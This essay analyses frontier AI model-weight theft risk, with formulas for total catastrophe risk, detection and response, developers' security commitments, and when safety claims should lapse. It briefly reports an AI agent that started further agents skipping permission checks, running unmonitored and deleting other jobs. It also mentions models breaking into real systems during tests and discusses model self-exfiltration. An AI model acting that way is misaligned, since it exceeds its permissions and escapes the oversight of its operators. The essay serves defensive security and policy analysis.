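Let g be the yearly risk of a catastrophe if the model is available only through the guarded service, u the risk if someone also holds an unguarded copy, and q the chance that someone does. Total risk is then

R = (1 − q)g + qu

Suppose that g is 0.1% and u is 2%. In the earlier examples, the chance of an undetected theft, q, was 0.5% for a crime syndicate and 15% for a state service. For the syndicate, total risk is about 0.11%, and theft adds little to it. For the state service, total risk is 0.385%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the possible stolen copy. In that case, halving g by improving the classifiers would lower the total only to about 0.34%, while halving q would lower it to about 0.24%.

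It is a mistake, though, to use the same u for both thieves. Two per cent might be right for a copy that anyone can download. A state service that keeps the model on its own servers would probably add much less risk of, say, an amateur biological attack, unless the copy spreads further. A member of its staff could leak it, the service could share it with a friendly group, or another thief could steal it again. If risk is 0.15% while the service keeps the copy to itself and 2% once it spreads, and s is the chance of spread, then

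u = (1 − s) × 0.15% + s × 2%

| Chance that the copy spreads (s) | Unguarded risk (u) | Total risk with q at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| One in three | 0.77% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 1.08% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 2% | 0.385% |

If the developer's limit is 0.2%, the case holds if the chance of spread, s, is at most one in three. There is little evidence about s. LLaMA appeared on 4chan the month after Meta began sharing it, but Meta had given it to many researchers, and an intelligence service would give far fewer people access to a stolen model.

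Unguarded risk also depends on which other models people can get. One opinion, published on ai.rud.is, is that the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is true of cyberattacks, stealing Mythos 5 would add little to what attackers can already do. A developer using this argument should test the free model on each dangerous task, because a model can match another at hacking and still be well behind it in biology.

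The safety case also covers a future period, but the 0.5% for a syndicate is only the chance that it already has a copy. If the syndicate also has a 5% chance of stealing the weights during the coming year, a stolen copy would be out for half the year on average, which adds about 2.5 percentage points. That raises q to about 3% and total risk from 0.11% to 0.16%.

The terms of the formula can also affect each other. Anthropic's August report warns that theft becomes more attractive as developers close other routes to a model without safeguards, for instance by checking customers more strictly. Suppose better safeguards cut g from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the chance of theft rises from 5% to 8% as a result. With u at 2%, total risk rises slightly, from 0.195% to 0.206%, yet a safety case that covers only the guarded service would show risk halving. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured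 the effect.

One objection is that these estimates are guesswork, since experts could easily disagree about whether u is 0.2% or 5%. With q at 15%, total risk is about 0.12% at the lower value and 0.84% at the higher. A developer should therefore publish the range and identify the estimate most responsible for it. Even a wide range is useful if it shows, as a single figure of 0.2% would not, that the decision depends on, for example, whether a state would keep its copy private.

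### Detecting a theft and responding

Since a developer can't recall stolen weights, what a response can achieve depends mostly on when the alarm comes.

If the thief is still copying, the developer can cut the connection and leave the thief with only part of the file. If the thief has the whole file, but encrypted, the developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key. The stolen file then stays unreadable unless the thief also took the old key or can break the encryption.

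Once the thief has a working model, the options are weaker:

- Cloud companies could look for the model on hardware they rent out. Running a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so a criminal group might have to rent it. A state has its own.
- Police could seize the servers and arrest the thieves, if they know where to look.
- Websites could remove public copies. This would stop some casual users, but people were already running LLaMA when Meta's takedown requests began to work.
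- Governments and companies could protect likely targets, by screening DNA orders more strictly or by fixing software flaws that the model can find.

The last of these has a partial precedent. Anthropic held back Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, so that defenders could use the model first. After a theft, defenders would not have that head start, though they might have more computing power than the thief.

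Suppose that these measures together would prevent 20% of the harm from a working copy, and that the developer notices 90% of thefts. If it always notices after the copying is finished, the share of harm that remains is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 82%. Perfect detection would only reduce this to 80%. But if the developer stops 60% of thefts during the copying and notices another 30% afterwards, the remaining share is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 34%. A claim to "detect and respond" therefore supports a safety case much more strongly if it means interrupting the transfer. Interruption is plausible if the thief sends terabytes through a monitored connection, but much less plausible if the thief walks out with a disk.

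Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a related argument, that catastrophic harm from "irreversible threats" arising from internal use of its models is "likely to be mitigated." One such threat is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to machines outside the company's control. thezvi rejects the argument, seeing no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 "would not be quite bad." A model that copies itself differs from a human thief in motive, but the developer has the same problem afterwards. In either case, a general expectation that the developer would cope isn't enough.

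Recent incidents also make it harder to assume that a developer would detect a theft promptly. ai.rud.is describes one in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and no monitoring covered any of them. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Copying model weights would not have deleted any jobs, so Anthropic might not have noticed a theft by the same route.

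A staged theft can support this kind of claim only if it continues after the first alarm. The developer needs to know who can cut off a cluster at three in the morning while it is serving paying customers, how long that person takes to decide, and how quickly the cloud company and the government respond. It should also agree beforehand on any measures that depend on outside organizations. A developer that hasn't spoken to any cloud company about searching for a stolen model can't count on such a search in its safety case.

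### What the developers write

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources.

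Anthropic said then that it made the exclusion because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This claim about u, the risk after a theft, is sensible for a model whose main danger is helping people with basic scientific training make weapons, because a state with its own weapons laboratories doesn't need that help. But the argument leaves out s, the chance that the state's copy reaches people who do need it. The argument also gets weaker as models improve, because a state might well want a model that finds unknown software flaws.

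By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report still excluded state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws, according to ai.rud.is, but it now added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently defend against such attacks. That inability is not a reason to think that the risk is small.

The standard also excludes employees who can get access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic calls them "sophisticated" insiders because of their access, not their skill. The judge called Linwei Ding's theft from Google feeble, but Ding would have counted as sophisticated if his job had given him such access.

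It is also unclear how the standard treats the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights are no more secure than the data centres that hold them. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, so on the essay's reading Anthropic has promised to withstand them, including those at the companies that host its weights. The essay concludes that Anthropic is unlikely to keep that promise and is therefore probably in breach of its own policy.

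One way to resolve this would be to count the cloud companies' staff as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. One critic estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers had expected 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee replied that, as they understood it, the standard covers people at partner companies who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic is highly protected against them.

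Whether that is right depends on the hardware. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff can't log in and read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine can attack it in ways that login controls don't address. Outsiders can't settle this, but Anthropic could avoid most of the confusion by listing which of each partner's staff the claim covers.

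After its models broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic described further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company cut the number of people with standing access to systems that hold weights and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Both changes should make theft harder. They also imply that access was wider and outbound traffic less restricted before, so a claim about the whole of 2026 would need separate estimates for the months before and after the changes.

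In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). None of the four kinds of claim includes the option of waiting. A developer that can't support any acceptable claim about theft can put off training the model, since weights that don't exist yet can't be stolen.

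Amodei also wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred caused the delay. That explains the decision to delay, but it isn't a claim that nobody has stolen Anthropic's existing models, and it doesn't show how hard anyone has looked for evidence of theft.

The other two large American developers were less specific in 2025, and may have revised their wording since. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at roughly RAND's SL2 for a model that could significantly help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties. According to the February 2025 version, such groups are unlikely to be able to steal weights, though a leak could be highly damaging. This reasoning has the same gap as Anthropic's reasoning about states, because a capable thief could steal the weights and a less capable group could then use them to cause harm.

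OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, listed access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and teams for threat intelligence and insider risk, but it didn't specify which thieves these measures should stop.

| Developer and date | What the claim specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Classes of thief in and out of scope | How likely theft is; the status of cloud companies' staff |
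| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A recommended level on RAND's scale | Whether its own systems meet that level; the effect of a leak by a stronger thief |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Types of protection | Which thieves they would stop |

None of these documents gives a probability that someone has stolen the weights. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but developers can meet this requirement without estimating how well their defences have worked.

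### Whether to leave out state thieves

There are good reasons for a claim to openly exclude state intelligence services. If RAND was right in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5, a developer that claimed to be safe from the most capable states would be wrong or bluffing. Critics who treat every stated exclusion as a scandal also give companies a reason to write vaguely, and OpenAI's list of protections is much harder to criticise than Anthropic's list of potential thieves. An open exclusion shows governments which part of the problem they would have to take on. And for some harms, such as a biological attack by a small extremist group, the thieves most likely to sell the model to the wrong people may be criminals and insiders, whom such a claim can still cover.

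But the excluded thieves may account for most of the risk. In the running example, the syndicate's 0.5% chance of holding a copy adds about 0.01 percentage points to yearly risk, assuming its copy would spread freely. The state, which the claim excludes, has a 15% chance of holding a copy. That adds about 0.02 points even if the state's copy has only a 5% chance of spreading, and 0.1 points if that chance is one in three. These figures also leave out harm from the state's own use of the model, for instance in cyberattacks, which may be the more serious danger.

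The exclusion is acceptable in a claim about security but not in a claim about total risk. "Our defences would probably stop a crime syndicate" can be true and useful whatever states do. "The risk of catastrophic misuse is below 0.2%" can't exclude states, because people harmed with a stolen model are harmed no matter who stole it. A developer can combine the two approaches by naming the thieves it can stop and putting an estimate for the others into the risk calculation:

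> "The chance that a crime syndicate holds our weights is below 1%. We can't show that no state service holds them, and our risk estimate assumes a 15% chance that one does. Yearly risk is then between 0.13% and 0.26%, depending mainly on whether that copy would spread."

With a limit of 0.2%, readers can't conclude from this wording that the model is safe enough, but they can see what to argue about. The developer could then look for evidence on spread, improve its defences, or ask whether the limit is right.

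Anthropic's plans for models that could automate AI research include "moonshot" security projects against the world's best-resourced attackers, according to thezvi, who thinks Anthropic isn't close to completing those plans and describes its weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3." The moonshot projects are no evidence about q until they produce something that testers can attack.

### When the claim should lapse

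A forecast that nobody will steal the weights needs an end date, because attackers and systems change. Later events can't make the claim that nobody had stolen them by 1 March false, but new evidence can show that it was wrong all along, or that the developer had less reason to believe it than the developer thought.

The developer can calculate the claim's end date from its estimates of the risk of theft. Suppose it claims that the chance of a syndicate holding a copy of the weights is below 1%, and currently estimates that chance at 0.5%. Theft by a syndicate has a 5% chance of happening each year, or roughly 0.4% a month, and monitoring misses one theft in ten. The chance of an undiscovered theft then grows by about 0.04 percentage points a month and reaches 1% after about a year. Without monitoring, it would reach 1% in about five weeks. So the claim could last up to a year, provided it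 lapses within a month if the monitoring fails.

Some events should reopen the claim before then:

- an alert that investigators can't explain
- the discovery that a control or alarm wasn't working
- a new copy of the weights at another site or company
- a breach elsewhere that used a method the developer hasn't checked for
- a new model that makes theft more attractive or its consequences worse

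Anthropic's classifiers provide an example of a reopened claim. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block biological requests were off for traffic from about 50,000 contractors. The setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic's February 2026 report had rated the relevant risk "very low", and in August the company changed that past rating to "low". To find out what had happened, it ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding messages by Anthropic's own testers, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them.

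The correction was possible because Anthropic still had the transcripts. For theft, the equivalent records are logs of outgoing traffic, logins and access to the weights. A developer should keep these logs for as long as it relies on the claim they support, and preferably longer. For most companies, that would mean far more than the 90 days that Mandiant found to be common.

Anthropic already reviews its risk on a rough schedule, with reports in February and August 2026. The Next Web notes that the second report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, so its findings were a month old when it was published. By early December they were almost five months old, and Anthropic had since changed who could access the weights and how data could leave its clusters. The policy behind the reports also changes. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions that took effect between 29 April and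 8 July, so a claim that the company meets its own security standard means little without a version number and a date.

Someone also has to decide whether an event is serious enough to reopen the claim, and a company about to release a model has a reason to decide that it isn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on outside review of risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, was based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find a weak argument, but they can't discover that an alarm has been off for months if the report doesn't mention it.

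Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, would be better placed to check a claim about theft. Anthropic has begun working with some, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring them by law. If they could read the security team's unresolved alerts and suspend the claim, the decision to suspend it would no longer rest only with the people who want to release the model.
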